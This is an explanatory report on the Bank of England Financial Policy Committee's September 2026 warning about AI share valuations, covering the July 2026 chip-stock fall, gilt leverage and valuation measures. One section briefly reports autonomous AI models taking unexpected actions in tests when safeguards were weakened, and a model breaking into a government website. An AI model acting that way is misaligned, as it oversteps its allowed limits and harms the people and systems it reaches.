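# The Bank of England's September 2026 warning on AI share valuations

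## What is the Financial Policy Committee, and how should its warnings be read?

The Financial Policy Committee (FPC) is the part of the Bank of England, the United Kingdom's central bank, that looks for dangers to the British financial system as a whole and tries to reduce them. It usually meets four times a year and publishes an account of each meeting. In the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), published on 30 September, the Committee warned that shares in AI companies could still fall more sharply than they had in July, and that a crash would affect global growth and government bond yields. How seriously to take the warning depends partly on what kind of body the Committee is and what it means by a risk.

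The Committee was set up in 2011 in response to the 2008 financial crisis, when the British government had to bail out some of the country's banks. According to the Bank of England's guide *Financial Policy Committee*, policymakers concluded that supervising banks one at a time was not enough. A bank can look safe on its own books but still depend, in an emergency, on selling the same assets to the same buyers as every other bank. The Committee has had its current legal basis since 1 April 2013.

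### Members, duties and powers

Thirteen people normally sit on the Financial Policy Committee, and the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) lists them. Six work at the Bank: Andrew Bailey, the Governor; the four Deputy Governors, Sarah Breeden, Clare Lombardelli, Dave Ramsden and (since July) Katharine Braddick; and Nathanaël Benjamin, who runs financial stability strategy. Nikhil Rathi has a seat as chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in financial markets. Gwyneth Nurse attends for the Treasury, the finance ministry, but has no vote. The other five are part-time external members who serve at most two terms.

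The external members tend to have experience in financial markets, and some have spent their careers at the kind of firm the Committee watches. Stephen Blyth used to run Harvard University's investment company and before that worked at Deutsche Bank and Morgan Stanley, according to the Bank of England's *Stephen Blyth appointed, and Randall Kroszner reappointed*. Financial News' *Chancellor appoints former JPMorgan vice chairman Daniel Pinto* (2026) reports that Pinto, a former president of the American bank JPMorgan Chase, will take over Jonathan Hall's seat in January 2027. External members may not lobby for any firm or sector.

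The Committee's first legal duty is to help the Bank protect and enhance the stability of the UK financial system. It does this by finding, monitoring and reducing systemic risks, which threaten the whole system rather than a single firm. Subject to that, it must support the government's economic policy, including its aims for growth and employment. John Healey, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, restated both objectives in HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), a letter to the Governor dated 28 October. Section 9C of the Bank of England Act 1998 does not authorise the Committee to act in ways it thinks likely to significantly harm the financial sector's capacity to contribute to growth over the medium or long term.

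In remarks to a Wharton–IMF conference, Breeden acknowledged that financial stability is hard to define and that people mostly understand it as the absence of instability. The Bank's working definition is that the financial system continues to provide vital services to households and businesses "in all states of the world, even when shocks hit". These services are making payments, turning savings into loans and insuring against risk. In *Review of the analytical framework supporting financial policy*, Bush, Hüser and colleagues base the whole case for a stable financial system on the economy's need for them.

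The Committee therefore warns about AI shares because of what a fall in their prices might set off elsewhere, not because its job is to keep share prices up. A crash that cost investors a great deal of money but left payments, lending and insurance running would not count as financial instability in this sense, and the Bank of England wrote in July that a shock to shares alone would be unlikely to threaten UK financial stability directly.

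The committee can give binding directions to the FCA and to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. Through the PRA, it can change how much capital banks must have to absorb losses, including a buffer that it can release in a crisis. It can also make recommendations, which the two regulators must either follow or publicly explain why they will not. It has used this power to limit the proportion of risky mortgages that banks take on. These powers do not cover a chipmaker in California or the price of its shares. Nor do bank capital rules cover the investment funds, insurers and other non-banks that hold about half of all financial assets in Britain and worldwide, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2023). For many of these investors, published warnings have to serve as a partial substitute for capital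 rules.

The FPC is easy to confuse with the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), whose main decision is the level of Bank Rate, the Bank's official interest rate. *Part II Monetary Policy* (1998) of the Bank of England Act makes the MPC responsible for monetary policy. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Committee* lists nine members, four of whom (Bailey, Breeden, Lombardelli and Ramsden) also sit on the FPC. The MPC has an inflation target of 2%, while the FPC has no comparable numerical target. The MPC takes its decisions by vote. In July 2026 its members split 6–3 in favour of holding Bank Rate at 3.75%, according to the Bank of England's *Bank Rate maintained at 3.75%* (2026), and in November they raised it to 4%. The FPC's September warning was not a decision about interest rates.

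### The Record and the Financial Stability Report

The Committee publishes two main documents. After each quarterly meeting it issues a Record, which opens with a few pages of headline judgements and then sets out the discussion in numbered paragraphs. The Record gives the members' views collectively ("the Committee judged", "the FPC agreed"). Twice a year, in the second and fourth quarters, the Committee also produces a Financial Stability Report (FSR), which the law requires and which goes to Parliament. The FSR contains the charts, data and modelling, and July's is 130 pages long.

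The Record of the Committee's 25 September meeting, published on 30 September, was the first since AI shares fell in July. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) was published on 7 July, and the July Financial Stability Report (FSR) used data only up to 25 June, so neither could take account of the fall. No FSR accompanied the September Record, so readers have to look for the detailed reasoning behind it in the July report or in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November. By November the Committee was describing "repeated swings" in what investors expected AI companies to earn.

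### Shares, bonds and borrowed money

A handful of market terms recur in all these documents. The figures below are invented, to show the arithmetic.

A share, also called "equity", is a slice of the ownership of a company. If a company has a million shares and each trades at £50, the company's market value is £50 million, and a person with 1,000 shares owns a thousandth of it. Nobody promises shareholders their money back. Their return depends on profits, some of them many years away, so a change in expectations can move a share price a long way in a day.

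A bond is a loan that investors can trade. Someone who lends £1,000 for a year at 4% receives £1,040 at the end. The yield is the return that a buyer earns at today's price. If the price of that bond drops to £990, a new buyer still collects £1,040 and so earns about 5%. Yields therefore rise when bond prices fall. The same rise in yield lowers the price of a longer bond more. A rise from 4% to 5% takes about £10 off the one-year bond but about £77 off a ten-year £1,000 bond that pays £40 a year. UK government bonds are called gilts. A higher gilt yield means the government pays more interest on new borrowing.

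Companies nearly always pay more to borrow than governments because they are more likely to default. The difference in interest rates is called the credit spread. If the government borrows for ten years at 4.5% and a company at 5.7%, the spread is 1.2 percentage points (120 basis points). On a loan of £100 million, the company pays an extra £1.2 million a year. Spreads widen when lenders become nervous.

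Leverage means borrowing money to hold a larger position than an investor's own funds allow. For example, a fund might put in £20 of its own and borrow £80 to buy £100 of shares. If the shares fall by 10%, the fund holds £90 of shares and still owes £80, so it has lost half its own money.

A correction is a marked fall in prices, conventionally 10% or more from a recent peak. An index that drops from 5,000 to 4,400, a fall of 12%, is in a correction. The Committee uses the word loosely, so the word alone doesn't indicate the size of a fall. The July FSR uses "sharp" correction for both the general risk to share prices and a modelled fall of 45% in the American market.

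### What a warning contains

FPC warnings describe a vulnerability, which is an existing weakness that would make a shock worse if one came. In October 2025 the Committee wrote that "the risk of a sharp market correction has increased", in the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025). By July 2026 the wording was that the risk "remains high". Neither statement gives a date or a probability for a correction.

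This is sensible because shocks are hard to foresee. In *Picking what matters*, a speech about how the Bank chooses its priorities, Benjamin described a world in which shocks "could come from all sorts of corners". Weaknesses are easier to observe, since people can measure how much hedge funds have borrowed or how much of an index a few companies make up. Bank researchers do have tools that put numbers on bad outcomes. *GDP-at-Risk as a Tool for Macroprudential Policy* (Lloyd and Manuel, 2022) describes one that estimates how badly the economy might do in an unlucky case, given current conditions. But the Committee doesn't give odds when it comments on share prices.

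Calm months cannot disprove a warning that gives no date, and a body whose legal duty is to look for risks will rarely report that it has found none. The Committee raised concerns about high prices for shares and other risky assets in October 2025, again in the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), and again in June. Its concern about valuations in September 2026 is therefore not very surprising in itself. The changes from one document to the next are more informative. In June, for example, the members singled out a substantial increase in the use of leverage in equity markets, and judged that several weaknesses had become more likely to give way at the same time. That judgement gives the direction of the change but not its size, so the chance could have risen from 2% to 4% or from 20% to 40%.

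It is fairer to judge a warning by whether the weakness it describes exists and would do the damage the Committee expects than by whether a crash followed.

### Vulnerability, trigger and amplification

That test is easier to apply with a distinction between vulnerability, trigger and amplification. A vulnerability is a standing condition, a trigger is the event that turns it into a loss, and amplification is the process that makes the first loss larger.

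The leveraged fund illustrates all of them. Its £80 of debt is the vulnerability, although it increases the fund's profits while prices rise. The trigger is a large company's poor results, which make shares fall by 10%. The fund now has £90 of shares and only £10 of its own money, so its shares are worth nine times its own money, up from five times. If its lender insists on five, the fund can keep only £50 of shares and must immediately sell £40 worth into a falling market. The sale pushes prices down further, and other funds hit their own limits and sell too. Amplification is the further fall in prices that these forced sales cause, beyond the first 10%.

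Something like this happened in the gilt market in 2026. The trigger was the conflict in the Middle East, which began in late February and closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for oil. Energy prices jumped and bond yields rose. The Bank of England reported that hedge funds, investment funds that often borrow heavily, had large leveraged positions in gilts and amplified the moves in yields as they cut those positions back. But the market coped. Funds could still borrow against their gilts from day to day, and pension-related funds that had been a weak point in the past had become sturdier. The Committee calls this sturdiness resilience, and it determines how much a shock is amplified.

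Amplification in one market need not spread to others. In November the Bank of England noted that hedge funds had helped push up French government bond yields by reducing their positions, but that little of this had spread to gilts.

AI is hard to place in this scheme because it fits more than one category. The July FSR describes it as creating new vulnerabilities, triggering old ones such as leverage, and raising the chance of shocks that reach Britain from abroad. A break in the supply of chips from East Asia, or disappointing results from one big company, would be a trigger. The weight of AI companies in the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, is a vulnerability. They made up around half of its value by June 2026, so such an event would matter even to people who had never knowingly bought an AI share.

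## What did the Bank of England say on 30 September 2026?

In the Record published on 30 September, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged that AI companies' valuations could still fall more sharply than they had in July. It also judged that weaknesses across the financial system had become more interconnected since its June meeting, and more likely to "crystallise" (turn into actual losses) together. It thought an AI crash would have wide effects on global growth and government bond yields.

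Those are opinions about what could happen. The Committee also reported things that had already happened, such as the rise in bond yields and the amount of AI-related borrowing. Over the next few days, Governor Andrew Bailey and the newspapers added their own interpretations. The phrase "not everybody always wins", which appeared in several headlines, comes from an interview Bailey gave the day after publication, not from the Committee.

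### What the Committee judged

A fall could be sharper than July's by being deeper or faster, so the judgement about share prices covers a wide range of outcomes. The Committee did not think July's fall had removed the danger, even though it had made AI shares cheaper, and trading over the summer may help explain why. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) cover the 15–16 September meeting of the American central bank's interest-rate committee. The official who manages the Fed's market operations told members that share prices had risen modestly since their previous meeting and that companies benefiting directly from AI investment had outperformed the rest of the market, so investors evidently still wanted these shares.

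The same official gave a reason to be less worried, saying that all of the rise in American share prices in 2026 came from strong actual and expected earnings, while price-to-earnings multiples (a share's price divided by a year's profit per share) had declined. This counts against the simplest version of the warning, that prices have risen faster than profits. It is weaker evidence against the version in which profit forecasts are too high, because the official's explanation relies partly on those forecasts.

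In June the Bank of England listed the weak points as the valuations of risky assets, government debt markets and risky credit markets, including private credit, which is lending by funds instead of banks or public bond markets. Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) reports that by September the Committee thought linked vulnerabilities were more likely to crystallise than it had in June. This judgement about interconnection does not mean that each weakness had grown.

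The links matter because they make the two shocks more likely to happen together. Suppose, for illustration, that a share crash and a disorderly jump in bond yields each have a one-in-ten chance of happening in a given year. If they are independent, the chance of both in the same year is one in a hundred. But if the same funds hold both assets with borrowed money, a share crash can force them to sell bonds. If half of all share crashes force enough sales to cause the jump in yields, the chance of both rises fivefold to one in twenty, although neither event is more likely on its own. The Committee could therefore be right that the system had become more dangerous even if the odds of an AI crash had not changed since June.

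The judgement about growth and bond yields connects AI shares to the Committee's legal duties. A share crash that also slowed the world economy and disturbed government borrowing would affect British households, firms and banks whether or not they owned AI shares, unlike the shock to shares alone that the Bank of England had played down in July. Yields could move either way. Investors who flee shares often buy government bonds, which pushes yields down, while funds that have to raise cash may sell bonds, which pushes yields up.

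Although the Committee had become more worried about markets, it did not ask banks to hold more capital, and kept its releasable buffer, formally the countercyclical capital buffer, at 2%. According to Financial News, it judged that the UK banking system remained appropriately capitalised and had high levels of liquidity, meaning cash and assets that banks can quickly turn into cash. British banks' underlying return on tangible equity, a measure of profit relative to shareholders' funds, had risen to 17.1% in the second quarter. Impairments, the losses that banks book on loans they no longer expect to recover in full, stayed low.

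The Committee's plan to reform the leverage ratio would loosen a limit on the kind of borrowing that worries it. The ratio limits a bank's total size relative to its capital, however safe its assets look. The Bank expects to consult on the changes in early 2027. According to Financial News, the proposals could raise the leverage capacity of UK banks with large trading businesses by around 5%. The Committee judges that some of this could reach hedge funds through equity prime brokerage, the business of lending money and shares to such funds. That would increase the risk of sharp falls in share prices and of losses to the lending banks. The case for the reform, which may be right, is that the present rule is disproportionate and poorly targeted.

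### What the Committee observed

By September, government bond yields in several advanced economies had reached levels not seen since 2008. Governments were again paying much more to borrow than they had for most of the years between, which left them less room to increase spending in response to a new shock. The high yields do not mean that a crisis like that of 2008 is under way. Yields were high in 2008 largely because central banks' interest rates had been high before the financial crisis, and they fell when central banks cut those rates in response.

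The financial system had coped with the rise. Financial News quotes the Committee as saying that "market adjustments have been mostly gradual". The pace matters a great deal to investors who have borrowed. If the yield on a ten-year bond climbs by one percentage point, the holder makes much the same loss whether it takes a year or three days. But a fund that bought the bond with borrowed money can find cash or reduce its position in an orderly way over a year, while over three days it may have to sell to whoever will buy. The Committee's observation is therefore reassuring about the kind of shock that had occurred up to September, but much less informative about a sudden one, such as a crash in AI shares.

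The Federal Reserve recorded that yields on US government bonds with maturities of two to ten years rose by around 0.35 percentage points between its previous meeting and mid-September. A rise of that size takes about $28 off the price of a ten-year $1,000 bond that pays $40 a year and initially yields 4%. Part of the increase reflected strong economic data and the expectation of higher official interest rates. People in the market also attributed it to geopolitical developments, uncertainty about the US Treasury's programme for buying back its own debt, and competition for investors' money from heavy borrowing to fund AI infrastructure. If they were right about AI borrowing, the AI boom was already raising governments' borrowing costs before any crash. But the Fed was only reporting their views, and did not estimate how much of the rise AI borrowing had caused.

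The Committee was less comfortable about gilts. Hedge funds' leverage in the gilt market was stable but elevated, and the risk of a sharp adjustment remained. Much of this leverage comes from gilt repo, in which a fund hands over gilts for cash and agrees to buy them back, often within days. The fund can use the cash to buy more gilts and repeat the process. If lenders decline to renew the loans, the fund has to sell gilts to repay them.

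These positions can shrink quickly. In opening remarks from July, the Bank of England (2026) said that hedge funds' net borrowing in gilt repo markets had fallen by around 40% between the December Financial Stability Report and mid-April, mostly in the five weeks after the Middle East conflict began. Borrowing had started to increase again at the end of May. The September description of borrowing as "stable" suggests that this increase had levelled off, though at a level that still concerned the Committee. The Committee said that the position underlined the importance of the Bank's work on making gilt repo more resilient.

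According to Dina (2026), in *‘Not everybody always wins’*, the Committee observed that global issuance of AI-related debt had reached about $450 billion by early September, more than double the total for all of 2025. The 2026 figure covers only about eight months, so the monthly pace rose even more, from less than $19 billion in 2025 (a total below $225 billion) to roughly $55 billion in 2026.

The total depends heavily on whose debt it includes. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank estimated in November that hyperscalers, the large technology companies that build most AI data centres, would issue more than $305 billion in AI-related bonds over the whole of 2026. That is lower than the September figure, despite covering a longer period, because it leaves out other borrowers such as chipmakers and data-centre operators. Neither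 figure measures the borrowers' ability to repay. A large, profitable company can carry a lot of debt, and rapid borrowing is a vulnerability only to the extent that repayment depends on AI revenue that may not arrive.

### Frontier AI and cyber risk

The Committee also discussed the risk that AI could misbehave or help attackers, a separate subject from AI share valuations. According to Financial News, it said that incidents in test environments during the third quarter had shown that increasingly autonomous models could take unexpected actions when safeguards were weakened. It said this reinforced its July view of frontier AI (the most capable models). A cyberattack that stopped a large bank from making payments would damage financial stability, as the Committee defines it, even if share prices did not move. Bailey had made a similar case to the G20 group of large economies in August, saying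 that "risks associated with frontier AI will not respect national borders", as Fitzgerald reported in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (2026). In the BBC interview he said that AI had created a "much more powerful way of uncovering vulnerabilities" in software, which could be a very powerful weapon in the wrong hands.

### Bailey's essay and BBC interview

On the day the Record came out, Bailey published an essay in the Bank's Insight series about the control of frontier AI, not share prices. Dina, drawing on the Guardian's report, quotes him calling the risks of these models "real and increasingly significant". Bailey asked whether society should keep the ability to set boundaries for AI systems and revise them as the technology changes, and answered "unequivocally yes". He proposed starting with rigorous testing of new models rather than with regulation. Regulators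 could then gradually turn the results into standards for the financial system.

In the BBC interview on 1 October, Bailey was asked whether an AI bubble could burst and replied, "You could see some correction of asset prices at some point." He said that the Bank was watching the money flowing into AI "very carefully", that it expected "some shocks" to markets and that it had to make sure the financial system was resilient. He also said that AI had "great potential to strengthen growth". His phrase "some correction" is milder than the Committee's judgement, because it could describe a fall smaller than July's, while the Committee was concerned with a larger one.

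Bailey gave a reason for expecting a fall. He said everybody in AI was "currently priced to be a winner", and history suggested that not everybody would be. His example was Netscape, which he described as the market leader in internet search before Google. Netscape was best known for its web browser, but the example still supports his point because the company lost an early lead in a technology that went on to succeed.

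The argument is that AI companies' share prices can together assume more sales than the market can provide. If five companies compete for one market, and each share price makes sense only if that company ends up with 40% of the sales, the prices together assume 200% of the market. Some shareholders must then be disappointed even if the technology does everything its makers hope, so someone can believe in AI and still expect AI shares to fall.

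However, it does not quite show that the whole group would fall. If investors merely learned which companies would win, the winners' shares might rise by as much as the losers' fell, and an index containing all of them would barely move. The index would drop only if the prices were too high in total, as they are in the example. Bailey's "everybody" implies that they are, but he gave no figures to support this.

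### What the newspapers added

Some of the coverage made the warning sound stronger or more specific. The headline of *AI boom could trigger severe market shocks, Bank of England warns* (2026), by The News International, includes the word "severe", which appears in none of the article's quotations from Bailey. The newspaper also wrote that the Committee saw a danger that a sudden change in investors' mood, combined with debt and high leverage, could amplify losses across global shares and credit. This fits the Committee's known concerns about leverage, but it is the newspaper's paraphrase.

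Drawing on a Bloomberg report, the Thai newspaper bangkokbiznews suggested in *BOE เตือนความเสี่ยงตลาดเงิน เมื่อเอไอปรับฐานรอบใหม่ ‘ไม่ใช่ทุกคนจะเป็นผู้ชนะ’* (2026) that fierce competition between AI companies, higher borrowing costs and public opposition to data centres might hold back the companies' growth. Any of these could plausibly trigger a fall in share prices, but the newspaper did not attribute them to Bailey or the Committee.

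The same article mentions the Bank's Systemic Risk Survey, which asks people at financial firms what most threatens the financial system. The Bank published the results on 30 September, and a record number of respondents named AI as a key risk. bangkokbiznews presents this alongside fears about AI safety, including OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models had broken into an Australian government website. Respondents who named AI might have meant cyberattacks, share prices or both, so the record number is poor evidence that the City shared the Committee's view of valuations.

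## What happened to AI shares in July 2026?

Between 22 June and 29 July 2026, shares in the world's largest chipmakers lost about 29% of their value. Shares in large American technology companies fell by about a third as much, and shares in Nvidia, the best-known AI chipmaker, ended July higher than they began it. This uneven fall matters because the Financial Policy Committee's warning uses July as its benchmark.

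### From the peak to the low

The usual measure of chip shares is the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 large chipmakers and their suppliers. It rose 97% between the start of the year and 25 June, the last day of data in the July Financial Stability Report. The index had set its record three days earlier, so the Bank's most detailed analysis of AI shares describes them very close to their peak.

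The first heavy losses came in the week before the US holiday on 4 July. Chip shares lost 12% in two sessions, according to The Next Web's *The AI chip trade cracked this week* (2026), while the Dow Jones, an index of 30 large US companies, reached a record. Investors were moving money from companies that build AI infrastructure to software companies that sell AI products. By 17 July the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index was 20% below its peak, the usual threshold for a bear market, according to 鉅亨網's *費半入熊市！19檔科技7月遭血洗跌逾25% Sandisk、美光最慘* (2026).

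The worst days came at the end of the month. On Tuesday 28 July the chip index was heading for its fourth loss in a row, Roytburg (2026) wrote in *‘A lot of panic around the AI investment’*, and South Korea's main index, the Kospi, closed almost 11% lower. The Korean exchange's circuit breaker, an automatic halt in trading after a steep fall, took effect for the eighth time that year. The Kospi is unusually exposed to chips because its two largest companies, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, make memory chips. In New York, the Nasdaq-100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, closed 9.5% below its record of 2 June, according to Axios' *Investors cool on red-hot chip stocks* (2026). Earlier that day it had briefly been down 10% from the record, the usual threshold for a correction.

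Chip shares then rose 8.3% in the last two days of July. The index still lost 21% over the month, its worst month since October 2008, and ended 23% below its peak, as Vlastelica (2026) reported in *Wall Street’s favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market*. Those figures imply that it was about 29% below the peak on 29 July, before the rally. Market Matters' *Philadelphia Semiconductor SOX Index* describes a fall of nearly 30% at the lowest point. Anyone comparing a later fall with July's could reasonably use 21%, 23% or 29%, depending on the dates chosen.

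| Index or share | Period | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | 22 June to 29 July | about −29% | calculated from Vlastelica |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | July | −21% | Vlastelica |
| Nasdaq-100 | 2 June to 28 July | −9.5% | Axios |
| Kospi (South Korea) | 28 July only | nearly −11% | Roytburg |
| Sandisk (memory and storage) | July | almost −50% | Vlastelica |
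| Intel | July | −35% | Vlastelica |
| Micron (memory) | July | −29% | Vlastelica |
| TSMC (Taiwan), American-listed shares | July | −15% | Vlastelica |
| Nvidia | July | rose | Vlastelica |

Before the rally, the losses were larger than the monthly figures show. Intel had been down 41% for the month and Micron 36%, according to a market report on Webull, a share-trading platform. KLA, which makes equipment for chip factories, had been on course for the worst month in its trading history, exceeding its 39% loss in October 1987.

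The companies in the chip index lost $2.2 trillion of market value in July. TSMC, which manufactures chips that other companies design, lost more than $380 billion, Micron lost $374 billion and Intel lost $247 billion. These three companies accounted for nearly half of the loss, and none of them is among the hyperscalers building the data centres.

The index also swung sharply from day to day. According to Vlastelica, in nearly half of July's 22 trading sessions it closed at least 4% higher or lower than the day before. A measure of how much it had moved over the previous 60 days reached its highest level since the start of the Covid pandemic.

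The fall followed a steep rise. The index was still up 65% for the year on 17 July, according to *How your winning stock-index fund can turn on a dime* (van Doorn, 2026), and up a little under 60% at the end of the month. In the most extreme case, Sandisk, $100 invested at the start of January was worth about $958 by the end of June and roughly $500 by the end of July. But someone who bought Sandisk shares in late June had lost almost half their money in about five weeks.

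### Who sold and who bought

The best-documented forced seller was Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It had invested in Sandisk and other companies tied to the AI boom. When these shares fell, the fund's lenders demanded more cash or security (margin calls), and it had to sell billions of dollars of technology shares to meet these demands. Hedgeweek, a trade publication, says the fund collapsed. There were signs of forced selling in Korea too, where Market Matters attributes SK Hynix's worst day in 18 years to investors selling holdings bought with borrowed money.

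It is hard to tell how much of the fall forced selling caused. The fund's sales were in the billions, while the index lost $2.2 trillion of value, but the two figures are not directly comparable. If a company has a billion shares and a few million of them change hands at a price $10 lower, its market value drops by $10 billion. When buyers are scarce, a few determined sellers can therefore reduce market value by much more than the amount they sell. But a documented collapse at one fund does not establish that borrowed money drove the whole fall, because many other holders had large profits and could have sold to keep them.

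The Bank already knew about the borrowing. On 14 July, three days before the chip index entered a bear market, Andrew Bailey told MPs that leverage had grown in recent months among hedge funds in equity markets and in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), baskets of investments that trade like a single share. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he adds that banks are connected to this borrowing because they are "the ultimate provider of liquidity". The problems at Situational Awareness are an example of what worried him, though we cannot tell from them how common such positions were.

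Small investors were buying heavily. In the last week of July they put a record net $12 billion into ETFs that hold chip shares. According to Bloomberg Intelligence, that was a quarter of the money flowing into all ETFs, although chip funds made up only 1% of total ETF assets. One popular choice was a fund offering three times the daily return on chip shares. These purchases probably helped the month-end rally, but they also left more households exposed to later changes in chip share prices.

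### How good were the explanations?

Commentators most often blamed doubts about AI spending. Chipmakers' sales depend on what the hyperscalers spend on data centres, so if that investment is not profitable, their orders will eventually shrink. By 13 July investors were already weighing high valuations and how long the spending boom could last, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. chip stocks hit rocky patch. What’s next?* (2026).

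These doubts showed most clearly at Alphabet, Google's parent company. In late July it reported the largest quarterly profit in corporate history and an 82% rise in cloud revenue. It also raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to as much as $205 billion, compared with $91 billion in 2025, and its shares then had their worst day of the year. The credit-rating agency Moody's wrote that the ultimate return on the hyperscalers' spending "is unclear".

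Yet in the short run, more spending by Alphabet means more orders for chipmakers. Ohsung Kwon, a Wells Fargo analyst, pointed out that if investors were worried about the return on AI investment, shares in hyperscalers and chipmakers should fall together. In July the correlation between the two groups was −31%, the lowest on record, so they tended to move in opposite directions. This suggests that for much of the month investors were choosing between parts of the AI business rather than giving up on all of it.

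There was also little sign that demand for chips was weakening. Roytburg reported that contract prices for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, were settling 20% to 30% higher for the third quarter, and that Google and Meta had signed five-year contracts with fixed prices and volumes. TSMC raised its revenue and spending forecasts in mid-July, but its American-listed shares still lost 15%. Matt Bryson, an analyst at Wedbush, argued that any cut by the hyperscalers would show up immediately in memory prices because the industry is so small.

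This is good evidence that the boom had not ended in July, but weaker evidence that the shares were worth their June prices, which also depended on profits several years away. Memory makers go through regular booms and busts, and high prices are normal just before a bust. Charles Lemonides of the investment firm Valueworks thought chipmakers' profit margins were so far above historical norms that they were likely to fall, though he did not know when.

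Competition from China was another popular explanation. On 27 July the Chinese memory maker CXMT began trading in Shanghai, and its shares rose 466% that day. A news report also said that a Chinese company had started mass-producing immersion deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. Bryson was unimpressed by both. He said Chinese firms had been able to use such machines for years but still lacked the more advanced extreme ultraviolet kind. He also expected CXMT to struggle to sell widely outside China.

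The timing also counts against the Chinese explanation. The chip index was already 20% below its peak on 17 July, ten days before CXMT's debut, and about 29% below it at the low, so roughly two-thirds of the fall came before the news. The reports that the AI company Anthropic was developing its own chip, which Market Matters mentions, also came too late, at the end of July. One would also expect a rival chip to hurt Nvidia, but Nvidia's shares rose over the month. Such news may have made the last few days of the fall worse, but it cannot explain why the fall began.

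Profit-taking fits the pattern better. Chip shares had been rising for 15 months, many investors held the same ones, and some of them decided to sell and take their profits. A market report reposted as Webull's *Chip Stocks' Worst Month Ever Versus Software* (2026) lists crowded positions first among its causes. Some of the shares that had risen most also fell hardest. In van Doorn's *19 (mostly) tech stocks that have fallen at least 25% in July* (2026), seven of the month's worst performers had still at least doubled since the start of the year. But profit-taking can explain almost any fall that follows a large rise, and it doesn't explain why investors sold in July.

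The July fall therefore had no single well-supported trigger. This is mildly worrying because it suggests that chip shares can fall by more than a quarter without a collapse in orders, a company failure or a clear change in the technology.

### Bonds, credit and the recovery

Little of the damage seems to have reached other markets. The Bank of England wrote in November that existing weaknesses had amplified some market moves since its July report, but that "spillovers across markets have been limited" and the British financial system had been resilient. This judgement covers July to November, including later swings in AI shares, and applies to bonds and corporate credit as well as shares.

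Government bond yields rose over that period, but the Bank attributed the British increase mainly to higher expected interest rates, which reflected expensive energy and resilient growth. The timing in the United States also counts against a link between yields and the crash. The Federal Reserve recorded a rise in American yields between its July meeting, which ended on the 29th, and mid-September. The rally in chip shares began on July 30th, so this rise came while share prices were recovering. In early July, a weak American jobs report had made investors think a rise in official interest rates much less likely, which would normally help share prices.

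Fed officials heard in September that AI shares had risen since the July meeting, when prices were close to their low, so these shares had regained some ground by the time the Financial Policy Committee met on 25 September. Chip shares recovered only about a fifth of their loss in the first two days of the rally, and the index would have needed to rise a further 30% from its end-of-July level to return to its peak. The Fed's description fits anything from a partial to a nearly complete recovery.

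### Two earlier falls

AI shares had fallen suddenly before. On 27 January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that it said had been cheap to train, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion. Investors feared that AI developers would need fewer chips than expected. The chip index fell about 9% that day, a much smaller drop than in July 2026 but a far faster one. The cause was also much clearer, although the model had been public for a week before the market reacted.

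By the middle of July 2026, a typical share in the main chip fund was down 22%, while a fund of software shares was up about 4%. This was nearly the reverse of early 2026, when software companies suffered because investors feared that AI tools would replace their products. The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC’s April Warning* (2026) mentions sharp moves in technology share valuations that had unsettled investors before the conflict in the Middle East began.

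In each of the three episodes, investors decided that AI would be bad for a particular group of companies, while shares in other companies held up or rose. For example, shares in Meta, a large buyer of chips, rose on the day of the DeepSeek fall. Investors did not lose confidence in chipmakers, hyperscalers and software companies at the same time, so these episodes don't show what would happen if they did.

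### What would count as sharper?

The Committee's warning concerns the valuations of AI companies, which have no official list or agreed index. July's fall is therefore a less precise benchmark than it sounds. A 15% fall would be considerably larger than July's in the Nasdaq-100, but only about half as large as July's in the chip index.

Chip shares have had worse months than July 2026, including October 2008, so a larger drop would not be unprecedented. The Bank's July report modelled a 45% fall in the whole American market, which is far larger than anything that happened that month, and we can learn little from July's losses about how the financial system would cope with such a fall.

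A future fall could also be faster. The July fall took more than five weeks from peak to low, so most borrowers had time to adjust, although Situational Awareness still ran into trouble.

How widely a fall spreads may matter most for the Committee's argument. AI companies make up around half of the S&P 500 by value. If they all fell by 29%, as the chip index did, and other shares didn't move, the S&P 500 would fall by about 14.5%. In July, gains at companies such as Nvidia offset some of the losses elsewhere. A broader fall would affect far more pension funds and households, and could plausibly slow the world economy.

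## How high are AI share prices, and what do they assume?

In September 2026, American share prices were at their highest since late 1999 relative to the profits companies had already made, a common measure of how expensive shares are. Relative to the profits analysts expected, prices in November were below their average for the previous ten years. Much of the disagreement about AI shares is over which profits to use.

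Most of these figures cover the whole S&P 500, but they are still informative about AI companies because those companies make up so much of the index.

### The excess CAPE yield

A price-to-earnings ratio based on one year's profit can be misleading. Profits fall sharply in a recession, so the ratio can jump just when shares have become cheap. The economist Robert Shiller popularised the cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio (CAPE), which divides the price by the average of ten years' inflation-adjusted profits.

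Suppose an index stands at 4,000 and its companies earned an average of 100 a year over the past decade, in today's money. The CAPE is 4,000 divided by 100, or 40. The earnings yield is 100 divided by 4,000, or 2.5%, so someone who spends £100 on the index gets a claim on £2.50 of annual profit. If the companies paid out all their profits, and those profits only kept pace with inflation, the buyer would earn 2.5% a year above inflation.

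That figure can be set against the real yield on a government bond, which is also a return above inflation. If a ten-year bond yields 4% and investors expect inflation of 2.5%, its real yield is 1.5%. The excess CAPE yield is the difference:

excess CAPE yield = (1 ÷ CAPE) − real ten-year bond yield = 2.5% − 1.5% = 1 percentage point

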